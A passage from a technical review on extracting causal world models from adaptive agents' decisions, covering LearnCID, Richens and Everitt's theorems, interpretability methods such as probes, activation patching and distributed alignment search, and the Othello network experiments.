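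Suppose a humid lawn adds 1 to the controller's utility, running the sprinkler subtracts 0.4, and rain always leaves the lawn humid. On one lawn, the sprinkler raises the chance of humidity on a day without rain from 0.1 to 0.9. On another, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. Watering on a day without rain therefore gains 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on either lawn. If someone forces the lawn to stay humid or dry, the sprinkler has no effect on either lawn, and if someone swaps humid for dry, the sprinkler does equal harm on both. An optimal controller therefore makes the same choices on the two lawns under every shift in the family, so nobody could identify the lawn from those choices.

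### What Ceriscioli and Mohan assume

Ceriscioli and Mohan proved that an agent able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model of its environment even when its actions affect that environment. They introduced their extraction algorithm, LearnCID, in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), and listed its assumptions in a longer workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*:

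- The extractor knows all the variables and the full utility function. There is one decision and one utility, the decision affects the utility directly, and every chance variable is an ancestor of the utility.
- The model includes all common causes and is "faithful", which means that no causal link is hidden by effects that exactly cancel.
- The extractor knows the decision's Markov blanket (its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects), along with all the arrows between these variables. It also knows the probability tables of the chance variables that the decision directly affects.
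- The agent's policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions.
- No single decision is best for every setting of the utility's other parents.

Knowing the lawn's table settles the question of the two lawns, because the extractor no longer has to infer the table. But this is a lot to know in advance, because the sprinkler's Markov blanket contains every chance variable, namely the month, the rain and the lawn. The extractor therefore starts with the whole graph and only has to find the probabilities of the months and of rain.

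The extractor can find the chance of rain from the point at which the controller switches to watering. Suppose it rains on a quarter of July days, so watering gains 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. The extractor leaves the weather alone with probability q and forces rain otherwise. Watering then gains 0.6q − 0.4 on average, so the controller starts to water when q passes two thirds. From this switch point and the lawn's table, the extractor works out that 75% of July days are dry.

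Ceriscioli and Mohan's own sprinkler example doesn't quite satisfy the last assumption. Suppose it rains so often in November that the controller leaves the water off. LearnCID then needs a setting of the utility's parents in which watering is better, but none exists. The only parent besides the watering decision is the lawn's humidity, and once that is fixed, watering just wastes water. The extractor could force a dry day instead of fixing the humidity, since how the lawn responds is already known.

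The requirement that the agent be optimal is harder to avoid. Richens and Everitt's second theorem allows some regret, but LearnCID takes an optimal policy oracle as input. In both workshop papers, Ceriscioli and Mohan say they are working on an extension to agents with bounded regret.

### How LearnCID works

The algorithm closely follows the proof for unmediated tasks, which reads probabilities from switch points and works upstream from the utility:

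1. Start with the variables that directly affect the utility, leaving out any that the decision directly affects. When no unvisited variable has a path to the utility except through the decision, go on to the variables that the agent observes.
2. For the current variable X, find a path from X to the utility through variables whose tables are already known. Force the variables off this path to fixed values.
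3. Test each possible cause of X and fill in the table for X from the agent's switch points, as in the earlier proof. Then move on to the causes just found.

Fixing a variable's value also stops the decision from acting through it, which removes the mediation if the variable is off the path. A variable on the path has to stay free, as the lawn does when the extractor is working on rain. For those variables, the algorithm uses the tables it already has.

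The user can supply prior causal knowledge as a list of variables whose direct causes they already know. For these, the algorithm varies only the known causes and fills in the table, without testing every other variable as a possible cause. Without such a list, the algorithm needs on the order of n²bⁿN queries in the worst case, where n is the number of variables, b is the most values any variable can have, and N is the number of samples for each switch point. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 million queries for ten yes-or-no variables and 1,000 samples per switch point.

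### One agent, two agents and repeated decisions

Ceriscioli and Mohan demonstrate the algorithm on a small task in which a decision D affects a variable B, and B may or may not affect another variable, A. The agent scores 1 if its decision matches A and 0 otherwise. In the true environment, the probability that A = 0 is 0.7 when B = 0 and 0.1 when B = 1.

Under do(B = 0), the agent chooses 0. The extractor mixes do(B = 0) with do(A = 1), which makes 1 the right choice, and finds a switch point at 5/7. The formula then gives 0.7 for the probability that A = 0. Repeating the steps under do(B = 1) gives 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B is a cause of A. These answers are correct, but the test is easy because fixing B cuts the only route from the decision to A, which makes the agent's task in each query unmediated.

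The second demonstration has two agents that share a utility function, but the first observes nothing and the second observes a variable Z. The extractor queries only the first agent and treats the second agent's policy as another probability table in the environment. Changing Z while X is fixed leaves the probabilities of Y unchanged, so Z doesn't cause Y. X does cause Y, because changing it alters those probabilities. An arrow from Y to Z would create a loop, and ruling it out completes the graph. Ceriscioli and Mohan conclude from the first agent's choices that Z, the only variable the second agent observes, is irrelevant to the task. Someone could use the recovered model to work out the best policy for the second agent.

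This works if the second agent keeps a fixed policy while the extractor changes the environment. If the second agent also adapts to each shift, the extractor can no longer attribute a change in the first agent's choices to the environment alone. The workshop papers present a single robust agent as sufficient to recover the complete model, whereas the later NeurIPS paper refers to identifying conditions under which one agent is sufficient.

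Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the algorithm to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts repeatedly and sees only part of the state. They copy two consecutive time steps into one diagram, treat the earlier decision as a chance variable and keep only the later reward. The algorithm then recovers the causal links within a time step and from one step to the next. Two steps are enough for the whole process if the mechanisms don't change over time, but can mislead if they do. For example, an extractor applied to a farm only in the rainy season would find that irrigation has no effect on the soil. Because the diagram contains only one reward, the oracle has to choose the best action for that reward. Most trained agents differ from this, since a reinforcement learning agent usually gives up some reward now to get more later.

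### Varying the goal instead of the environment

The tester in *General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the transition function lists this probability for every s, a and s′. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching an engineer and then raising the alarm, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

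The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the full state, and never randomises. Here δ is a proportion, so an agent with δ = 0.5 is at least half as likely as the best possible agent to achieve each goal up to depth n.

To measure P, the tester gives the agent an either-or goal. Take a robot that pushes a sticking door, which opens with probability 0.7. The tester tells it to do one of two things:

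- honk, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- flash its light, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot must commit to a choice with its first action, so the tester can see the choice before the robot pushes anything. When k = 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times, so the best choice is to flash the light. When k = 7, the chance of at most seven openings is 62%, so the robot should honk. The tester raises k until the robot switches, subtracts a half from that k, and divides by the number of attempts. This gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65.

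The switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of attempts times P. The count k plays the same role as the mixing proportion q in the doctor example, and the tester again has to know the agent's goal.

Even a surprisingly poor agent is good enough. With δ = 0.5, the robot may pick the worse option as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It could then switch only at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate would be between 0.55 and 0.75.

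For any P, n > 1 and δ < 1, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof shows that the switch must come within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes. Each attempt takes two steps and the signal takes one, so a goal of depth 51 allows 25 attempts. If P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 for an agent with δ = 0 and 0.14 for one with δ = 0.5. Halving the agent's success rate therefore raises the error bound by only about 0.04, and deeper goals can offset the increase.

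For rare events, the guaranteed maximum error can be larger than the probability being estimated. If P = 0.01, the same depth guarantees an error of at most 0.02 for a perfect agent, so the model could put the probability at zero or at three times its true value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 at P = 0.5 requires goals of depth 5,001. This requirement is pessimistic for good agents, because the error shrinks roughly as 1/n when δ is close to zero and n is large.

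The search uses at most one query per attempt. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, so 25 attempts per combination would take up to 50,000 queries. A binary search over k reduces this to about 10,000.

### Less than a causal graph

The procedure recovers how the agent's actions affect the next state. Like other transition models, the recovered model doesn't determine how the variables within a state affect one another. An agent doesn't need to know this if only its goals change. *General agents contain world models* points out that the transition function alone is enough to plan perfectly for every goal, even though almost every transition function over two variables X and Y is compatible with both X → Y and Y → X.

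Suppose the sprinkler controller also reads a moisture sensor. It can pursue any goal involving the lawn and the reading without knowing which affects the other. But if someone pours a glass of water over the sensor, the controller has to know that the lawn is still dry. So adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. LearnCID can recover the direction of the causal arrow between the lawn and the reading because the extractor intervenes on the variables themselves.

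### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is not useful for agents that can handle only goals of depth 1. A second theorem in the same paper shows that no procedure could give a useful bound for "myopic" agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action.

A myopic agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target states, but not how likely that action is to reach them. Its choices would also be optimal in an environment where every action has the same effect, and there any given outcome could have any probability from 0 to 1. The agent's policy therefore puts no limits on any transition probability.

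The doctor's decisions were also one-off, but they revealed probabilities because the extractor could mix the doctor's unknown ward with a known one in any proportion. With a myopic agent in a fixed environment, the extractor can adjust neither q nor k. An agent that optimises only the next outcome may still contain a model of its environment, but competence at its task isn't evidence that it does.

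### The test on trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then used a simplified form of the algorithm that asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was:

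| Training steps | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Agents with more training could handle deeper goals while keeping their mean regret at or below 0.04. As this depth n increased, the mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, the rate in the theorem.

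The agents did not satisfy the theorem's competence assumption, so its guarantee did not apply to them. At every amount of training and every goal depth, they had a regret of 1 on some goals, meaning they had no chance of achieving those goals even though an optimal agent could. The recovered models were still accurate on average, so low average regret may be enough in practice, though nobody has proved this.

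The result is weaker evidence about whether ordinary networks learn world models, because the agents were model-based. Each one estimated a transition function from its training data and planned with it. The extraction algorithm didn't have access to this internal model, but the model was already known to exist. The remaining error also seems to come from the agents' models. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 trials for each pair of state and action, and if an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 trials will be off by about 0.03 on average, which is almost exactly the error in the bottom row of the table. Deeper goals thus seem to have helped the algorithm recover the agents' models more precisely, while only more training made those models more accurate.

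### Randomised agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent sees the full state and never randomises.

Randomising lets an agent hedge. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between honking and flashing its light gets at least half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. The new theorem therefore requires δ < 0.5. With m attempts, the error is at most

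√( 2P(1 − P)L / m ) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

For P = 0.5 and 25 attempts, the two bounds compare as follows:

| δ | Agent never randomises | Agent may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | no guarantee |

The gap in the top row comes from the proof method, because an agent with no regret can randomise only when its options are exactly tied. The gap widens in the rows below partly because an agent that hedges reveals less information. Both bounds shrink as 1/√m when the goals get deeper. The randomised version assumes that the tester can see which action the agent is more likely to take. A tester who sees only one action per query would have to repeat each query to estimate this, which is the same finite-sample problem as in the first theorem.

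Hiding part of the state does not reduce accuracy any further. The same bound holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. The robot can wander at random and is certain to push the door eventually. It needs knowledge only for its first decision, whether to honk or flash, and for that it must know how often the door opens.

Cifuentes acknowledges how much this result depends on the set-up. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could tell no states apart would not need to know anything about them. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The result is therefore best read as being about agents that understand goals involving things they can't see, much as the doctor had to understand descriptions of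 diseases she couldn't observe.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The full either-or goal with 25 attempts lists every possible order of successes and failures, about 34 million sequences. The simpler version has only two sequences, one all successes and the other all failures, like the goals in the experiment. If the door opened with a probability of 0.2, an optimal robot would bet on seven failures in a row (21%) over one success (20%), but on one success over eight failures (17%). Those two choices show that the probability is between 0.188 and 0.204. For agents that don't randomise and have δ < 0.5, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, and the number of search queries per transition grows in proportion to n.

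## Methods for finding the causal model inside the network

To find out whether an agent stores the causal model that can be recovered from its choices, researchers have to examine its weights, the numbers that training sets, and its activations, the numbers its units compute for each input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can break a network into parts and work out what each does, or they can start with a concept and look for the part that corresponds to it. The second approach suits this problem because behavioural extraction has already supplied a causal model to look for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", in which researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the activations for it.

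### Probes

A probe is a function trained to predict a variable from a network's activations, using many inputs for which the variable's true value is known. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activations, and a nonlinear one is usually a small network with one or two hidden layers. If a network plays the doctor who decides whether to give the painkiller, one could record its activations under many shifts and train a probe to predict how common disease Y is on the ward.

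Nonlinear probes can decode more variables than linear ones, but their success is weaker evidence that the network itself computes those variables. If one unit encodes whether a patient has disease X and another encodes whether they have disease Y, no linear probe can tell whether the patient has exactly one of the two, whereas a probe with a couple of hidden units learns this easily. But the probe is then making the comparison, which the network may never do. This is why Li and colleagues allow only simple functions, chosen in advance.

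A linear probe can mislead too. If the doctor network has a separate input unit for each shift label, a linear probe on the raw input can predict the prevalence of Y perfectly by learning one number per label. Finding the prevalence deeper in the network then isn't evidence that the network calculated anything. The network also may not use the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues imagine activations split into two blocks, where one block contains a perfect model of the world but the later layers read only the other. Sharkey and colleagues also object that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

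### Activation patching

To find out whether a network uses some part of its activations, researchers change that part and watch the output. Activation patching takes in two inputs on which the network behaves differently, a "clean" one and a "corrupted" one, and a set of components to test. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted input, but overwrites the chosen components with their values from the clean run. The result is a recovery score,

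recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted),

where g measures the behaviour of interest. A score of 0 means that the patch restored none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means that it restored all of it.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applied this score to GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary and the model has to supply her name. The quantity g measured how strongly the model favoured "Mary" over "John". Restoring three attention heads, the components that carry information between words, recovered 96% of the behaviour, and restoring 13 recovered 97%.

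These scores identify components that affect the network's decision, but they don't show what the components encode. Suppose copying one unit's activation from a run labelled do(X = 1) into a run labelled do(X = 0) makes the doctor network give the drug instead of withholding it. The unit might carry the prevalence of Y, the drug's expected payoff, the finished decision or the label itself. To tell these apart, the researcher must predict what each swap should do.

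### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention overwrites activations in the same way, but the researcher compares the result with a prediction from a high-level causal model. The method takes a network, a proposed causal model, and an alignment that assigns each of the model's variables to some of the network's units. The researcher picks a "base" input and a "source" input. They set one of the model's variables to its value on the source and work out the model's answer for the base. They then do the same in the network with the units aligned to that variable. If the two answers differ, the alignment is wrong.

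Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. It has two hidden units,

H₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b and H₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b,

and answers "true" when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed model has one variable that stores a, another that stores b, and an output that is true when both are 1.

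Suppose H₁ stores a. Take a = 0, b = 1 as the base and a = 1, b = 1 as the source. In the causal model, replacing the stored a with 1 makes the answer true. In the network, H₁ changes to 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the answer is false. This alignment is therefore wrong, even though the network answers every ordinary input correctly.

The formal condition for causal abstraction requires the two to agree under every intervention. Let L be the network, H the model, and τ the function that translates the network's values into the model's. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention I ← i on the network,

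τ( L_{I←i}(x) ) = H_{τ(I←i)}( τ(x) ).

The left side changes the network and translates the outcome, while the right side translates the change and makes it in the model.

Trained networks rarely satisfy this exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps for which the two answers agree:

IIA = (number of base–source combinations with matching outputs) / (number of combinations).

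*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* explains that an IIA of 1 for every variable means each swap has the same effect in the network as in the causal model.

A wrong alignment can still get a high score. The tiny network has 16 combinations of base and source for H₁, and only the one above fails, so the false claim that H₁ stores a has an IIA of 94%. Even a network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because "false" is the right answer for 12 of the 16.

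The swap also put the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, the pair (0.60, 0.94). A network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

### Distributed alignment search

The tiny network stores a and b across its units rather than in individual ones, because its weights rotate the point (a, b) by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back makes the first coordinate equal to a and the second equal to b. Swapping coordinates after this rotation produces outputs that match the causal model every time. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such rotations automatically.

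DAS takes in a trained network, a high-level model, a layer to search, and the number of dimensions each variable may occupy. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the network and the model, and start with an arbitrary rotation R of the layer's activations.
2. Run a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations with R.
3. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the source, and leave the base's other coordinates alone.
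4. Rotate back and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Adjust R slightly to bring the output closer to the model's prediction, and repeat with new pairs.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) returns a rotation of the layer's activation space and an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Coordinates not assigned to a variable hold whatever else the layer computes. The user has to find the right number of dimensions for each variable by trial and error. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), instead learns a mask over the coordinates, which sets the size of each subspace during training.

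Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the results. DAS aligned the first hidden layer with this algorithm at an IIA of 1.00. A search over groups of individual neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the one DAS found reached 0.73. When the proposed model instead stored the identity of the first object, DAS scored about 0.5, which is chance. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to fit the rotation, so they are somewhat inflated, but the gap between the two proposed models is large.

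A subspace can also get a perfect score without holding the variable it appears to hold. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. So the layer stored the two words, and later layers worked out the relation. The equality network's subspace did not split this way. A subspace in the doctor network that appears to hold the drug's expected payoff could likewise hold only a copy of the shift label, which later layers use to look up the payoff.

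DAS can also create some of the agreement it measures. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. DAS raised IIA when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was more random structure to search, but not in small networks. Restricting DAS to rotations matters for the same reason, since researchers have proved that maps with no limit on their flexibility can align almost any network with almost any algorithm.

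The choice of swaps matters as much as the choice of map. Asiaee simplified a layer of 512 units in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and measured how often the simplified network and the original agreed after matching swaps. Each retained coordinate had a fixed chance of being swapped:

| Simplified layer (256 dimensions) | IIA, 10% chance of swap | IIA, 50% chance of swap |
|---|---|---|
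| Keep the units that vary most | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Merge units with learned maps | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Keep units at random | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Even a random half of the units scores 95% under mild swaps, so an IIA score means little unless one knows which swaps it averages over and how well a deliberately poor explanation would have scored. Asiaee's main contribution is a way to put confidence intervals around these scores that stay valid even if the researcher stops early or concentrates on likely failures. But Asiaee points out that estimating a score accurately doesn't show that the proposed model captures the real causal structure.

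For the doctor network, the most informative swaps are those that should change the decision. If most test cases lie far from any switch point, a swap will rarely change the correct decision, and almost any alignment will look good.

### When a network has learned a world model

Li and colleagues combine probes and interventions in one set of criteria. In symbols, their definition of a world model requires two simple functions, g and φ, such that

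g(z(w)) = φ(w) for every w.

Here z(w) is the network's activations when it observes a world in state w, g is the probe, and φ simplifies the world. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner sees a living room through a camera, and φ reduces the room to the robot's position on a floor plan.

The requirement that no equally simple function can read a "learned" model from the raw input is hard to meet, because data often already contain a model of the world. In many systems with n changing quantities, for instance, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct the whole state. A network fed those readings would contain an image of the full system even if it had learned nothing. To check for this, Li and colleagues suggest replacing the network's early layers with a random function and testing whether an equally simple probe still works.

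A model is "emergent" if it also isn't a simple function of the output. For example, sentiment isn't emergent in a network that outputs the sentiment of a review, because the network's activations must contain it.

The remaining criteria concern whether the network uses the world model. A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way. In 2017, researchers found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network wrote negative reviews when they fixed the neuron at 0 and positive ones when they fixed it at 1, but the neuron didn't determine each character. A "causally complete" model determines the entire output, so two sets of activations with the same model state always lead to the same output. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete model in a system like ChatGPT,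 but think it is possible for networks trained on artificial tasks.

The doctor network could meet the stronger condition. With the payoffs in the example, giving the drug pays

−2 + P(X = 1) + 4·P(Y = 1)

on average, where both probabilities describe the ward after the shift. Neither number is enough by itself. If 40% of patients have Y, the doctor should withhold the drug when nobody has X and give it when everybody does. Together they settle every decision, so a network that decided by reading these two numbers would have a causally complete world model.

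The network still might not have a causal model of the diseases. It could contain a table of the two numbers for each shift label, with nothing that represents the effect of X on Y. A network can therefore satisfy all of Li and colleagues' criteria without representing any mechanism.

### Finding the high-level model as well

All these methods need someone to propose variables to look for. People may not know what to propose for a network that predicts protein structures. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the activations instead.

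They assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. If ten neurons each affect ten others, the full graph has 100 arrows, but a single factor between the two groups reduces this to 20. Saulus and colleagues prove that when a network has this structure and the factors are fixed functions of the neurons that feed them, the graph over the factors is a causal abstraction of the graph over the neurons. Their method takes in activations and the number of factors. It then looks for the graph and functions that best predict each neuron from its factors, under three constraints:

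- Arrows run only from earlier layers to later ones, or at least never form a loop.
- The graph has few arrows.
- Each factor has "anchors", at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that only that factor feeds.

The anchors make the division into factors unique, apart from their order. However, any reversible recoding of a factor's values generally fits equally well, though in the linear case the values can only be stretched or shifted.

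Saulus and colleagues tested the method on artificial systems with known factors. The learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones across 13 settings where perfect recovery was theoretically possible. In the settings where they report the comparison, deliberately mixing the factors together still gave correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7, so the 0.83 average is less impressive than it looks.

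They also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6, and used the method to learn three factors from the 96 hidden units. One would expect such a network to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. On a measure that detects nonlinear relationships, the learned factors scored 0.72 against the expected concepts and 0.07 against irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. The evidence is strongest for divisibility by 2, which had an ordinary correlation of 0.80 with one factor. Divisibility by 3 reached only 0.32 on the nonlinear measure. Divisibility by 6 scored 0.55, but it is the network's output, so it isn't emergent by Li and colleagues' standard.

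Saulus and colleagues note that a low score is hard to interpret, because the network may use another strategy that works only up to a million. They haven't yet tested whether changing a factor steers the network as the learned model predicts. The user also has to know the right number of factors, which is a serious limitation when studying a system that nobody understands.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also learn the high-level model, but from an agent's behaviour. They add a small random push to each action the agent takes and record the states, actions and total reward. The method then learns one function that condenses all the states and actions of an episode into a single number, Z, and another that condenses the pushes into a single intervention on Z. Training adjusts both functions until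 a simple linear model, in which Z causes the reward, responds to interventions in nearly the same way as the full system. Under mild conditions, if an exact solution exists and noise enters the system additively, that solution is unique up to the scale and zero point of Z. To keep Z interpretable, they build it as a sum of terms that each depend on one quantity at one time step.

The method revealed flaws in trained agents. One agent that had learned to swing a pendulum upright earned more reward when it swung clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another let the pendulum tip over after raising it, and the learned intervention correctly indicated that turning it harder the other way would help. In simulated table tennis, a robot arm earned less reward when it swung forward too early, and it had trouble with balls near the outer edge of the table or close to the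 net. The positions of 400 missed balls fitted this pattern.

Kekić and colleagues' method doesn't use the policy network's activations, so it can't distinguish two agents that act alike. It also explains what affects the reward in the real environment, which may differ from what the agent's model predicts. It is more useful for suggesting variables to look for inside the network.

### What to look for in an agent that knows the shift

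If the doctor network calculates its decisions from a causal model, its activations should contain the prevalence of X and of Y under the current shift, in parts that researchers can swap separately. Suppose the base run is labelled do(X = 0), and the doctor withholds the drug. The source run is an ordinary ward, where half the patients have X and 45% have Y. Copying both prevalences into the base run should make the network give the drug, because the expected payoff becomes 0.3. Copying only the prevalence of Y should leave the decision unchanged, because the expected payoff is then −0.2. If the network stored only its decision, researchers would have no separate part to copy for the prevalence of Y.

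The mechanisms are harder to find. The chance of Y in a patient without X is 0.2 for every shift label, so a probe has no variation to learn from, and swapping activations between queries can't change that value. The mechanism appears in how one part of the network responds to another. If the network calculates Y from X, then setting the part for X to 0 should bring the part for Y to 0.2, and setting it to 1 should bring it to 0.7. Changing the part for Y should not change the part for X.

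Researchers must also find where the label acts on the mechanism. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) formalizes this action as an "interventional", a function that takes an old mechanism and returns a new one. Under do(Y = 1), for example, the new mechanism ignores X, so changing the part of the network for X should no longer affect the part for Y. Under a shift that reverses everyone's Y status, setting X to 0 should give a prevalence of 0.8 instead of 0.2. Researchers could copy the label's effects from one run to another, layer by layer, to find where this change happens. If the label affects only the final choice between giving and withholding, the network has no mechanism for the label to alter.

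### Two agents that always agree

This illustration uses arithmetic, not experimental results. Agent A stores the probabilities from the doctor example, including P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2, and computes each decision from them. Agent B, like the dispatcher with the manual, stores only a list of switch points for pairs of interventions and the decision on each side of each point. Both agents make the same choices for every mixture of two interventions.

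Now edit one stored number in each. In A, change 0.2 to 0.6. In B, change the switch point for do(X = 0) mixed with do(X = 0, Y = 1) from 0.625 to 0.9. In the table, q is the share of the intervention named first:

| Interventions mixed | Both agents before | A after the edit | B after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) alone | withhold | give | withhold |
| do(X = 0), do(X = 0, Y = 1) | withhold above q = 0.625 | always give | withhold above q = 0.9 |
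| do(X = 0), do(X = 1) | withhold above q = 0.6 | always give | withhold above q = 0.6 |
| do(X = 0), do(X = 0, Y = 0) | always withhold | give above q = 0.833 | always withhold |
| do(X = 1), do(X = 1, Y = 0) | give above q = 0.357 | give above q = 0.357 | give above q = 0.357 |
| do(Y = 0), do(X = 0, Y = 1) | withhold above q = 0.571 | withhold above q = 0.571 | withhold above q = 0.571 |

A now gives the drug under do(X = 0), because the expected payoff has risen from −1.2 to 0.4. It no longer switches in mixtures of do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), where it used to start giving the drug once do(X = 1) reached 40%. It gains a switch in the fourth row. The last two rows don't change, because those interventions don't use the edited probability. All of A's answers still fit a single causal model, in which Y is more common among patients without X.

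Only one of B's answers changes, and its choices no longer fit any causal model, because the edited switch point implies that 44% of patients without X have Y while the third row still implies 20%. A larger test would make the difference between A and B clear. Two yes-or-no variables have 16 local interventions, counting the one that does nothing, and these form 120 pairs. A uses its stored probability for 75 of those pairs, while each of B's switch points affects only one. The sign of a stored mechanism is therefore that editing it changes the answers to many queries coherently and leaves the answers that don't depend on it unchanged.

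The queries have to be varied enough to distinguish A from an agent C that stores the drug's expected payoff under each intervention and averages these payoffs for mixtures. Changing C's stored −1.2 to 0.4 would reproduce every entry in A's column. A query that combines do(X = 0) with a shift that reverses everyone's Y status would separate them. Before the edits, both agents give the drug, because 80% of patients have Y under this combination. After the edits, A puts this figure at 40% and withholds the drug, but C still gives it because it stores the payoff for that combination separately.

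In a real network, an edit may also change more or less than intended. Suppose that A reads its two probabilities for Y from two directions in its activations with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Raising the first probability by 0.4 would then raise the second by 0.12, from 0.7 to 0.82, and the switch point in the fifth row would move from 0.357 to 0.305. A would fail part of the test despite having a causal model. If A instead kept another copy of the probability elsewhere, the edit might have no effect.

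Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove an upper bound on this kind of spillover. The bound grows with the average squared overlap between features and with the square of the size of the edit. They reduced the overlap in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by fine-tuning it around a dictionary of 65,536 nearly perpendicular features. They then replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" while the model solved a word problem about the letters Mike writes. The model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer, 624 pages a year. The retrained models solved about as many maths problems as one trained without the constraint on overlap. But the fine-tuning changes the network, so a mechanism found afterwards may not have existed in the original.

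## Experiments on networks trained in games and mazes

Because games and mazes have known rules, researchers can check what they read from a network against the true state of the game, and compare the effect of an edit with the effect the rules imply. Experiments on games are the closest researchers have come to testing the doctor network.

How far an experiment bears on the theorems depends on whether anyone measured the network's performance under a defined set of shifts before looking inside it. It also depends on whether the researchers found a representation of the current state, a plan for what the agent will do, or a mechanism, and on whether their edits changed the network's behaviour as the true rules predict, including in positions unlike any in training.

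### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Someone who hears only the list of moves has to work out all these colour changes to know what the board looks like.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on such lists. The network has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, and it learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play. Its training data included neither a board nor the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the released network and found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions. After a forced pass, which the list of moves doesn't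 mark, it did so in 98.67%.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes were 88% to 98% accurate, but linear probes were only 76% to 79% accurate. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained the gap by showing that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two, just as it could not tell whether a patient has exactly one of two diseases.

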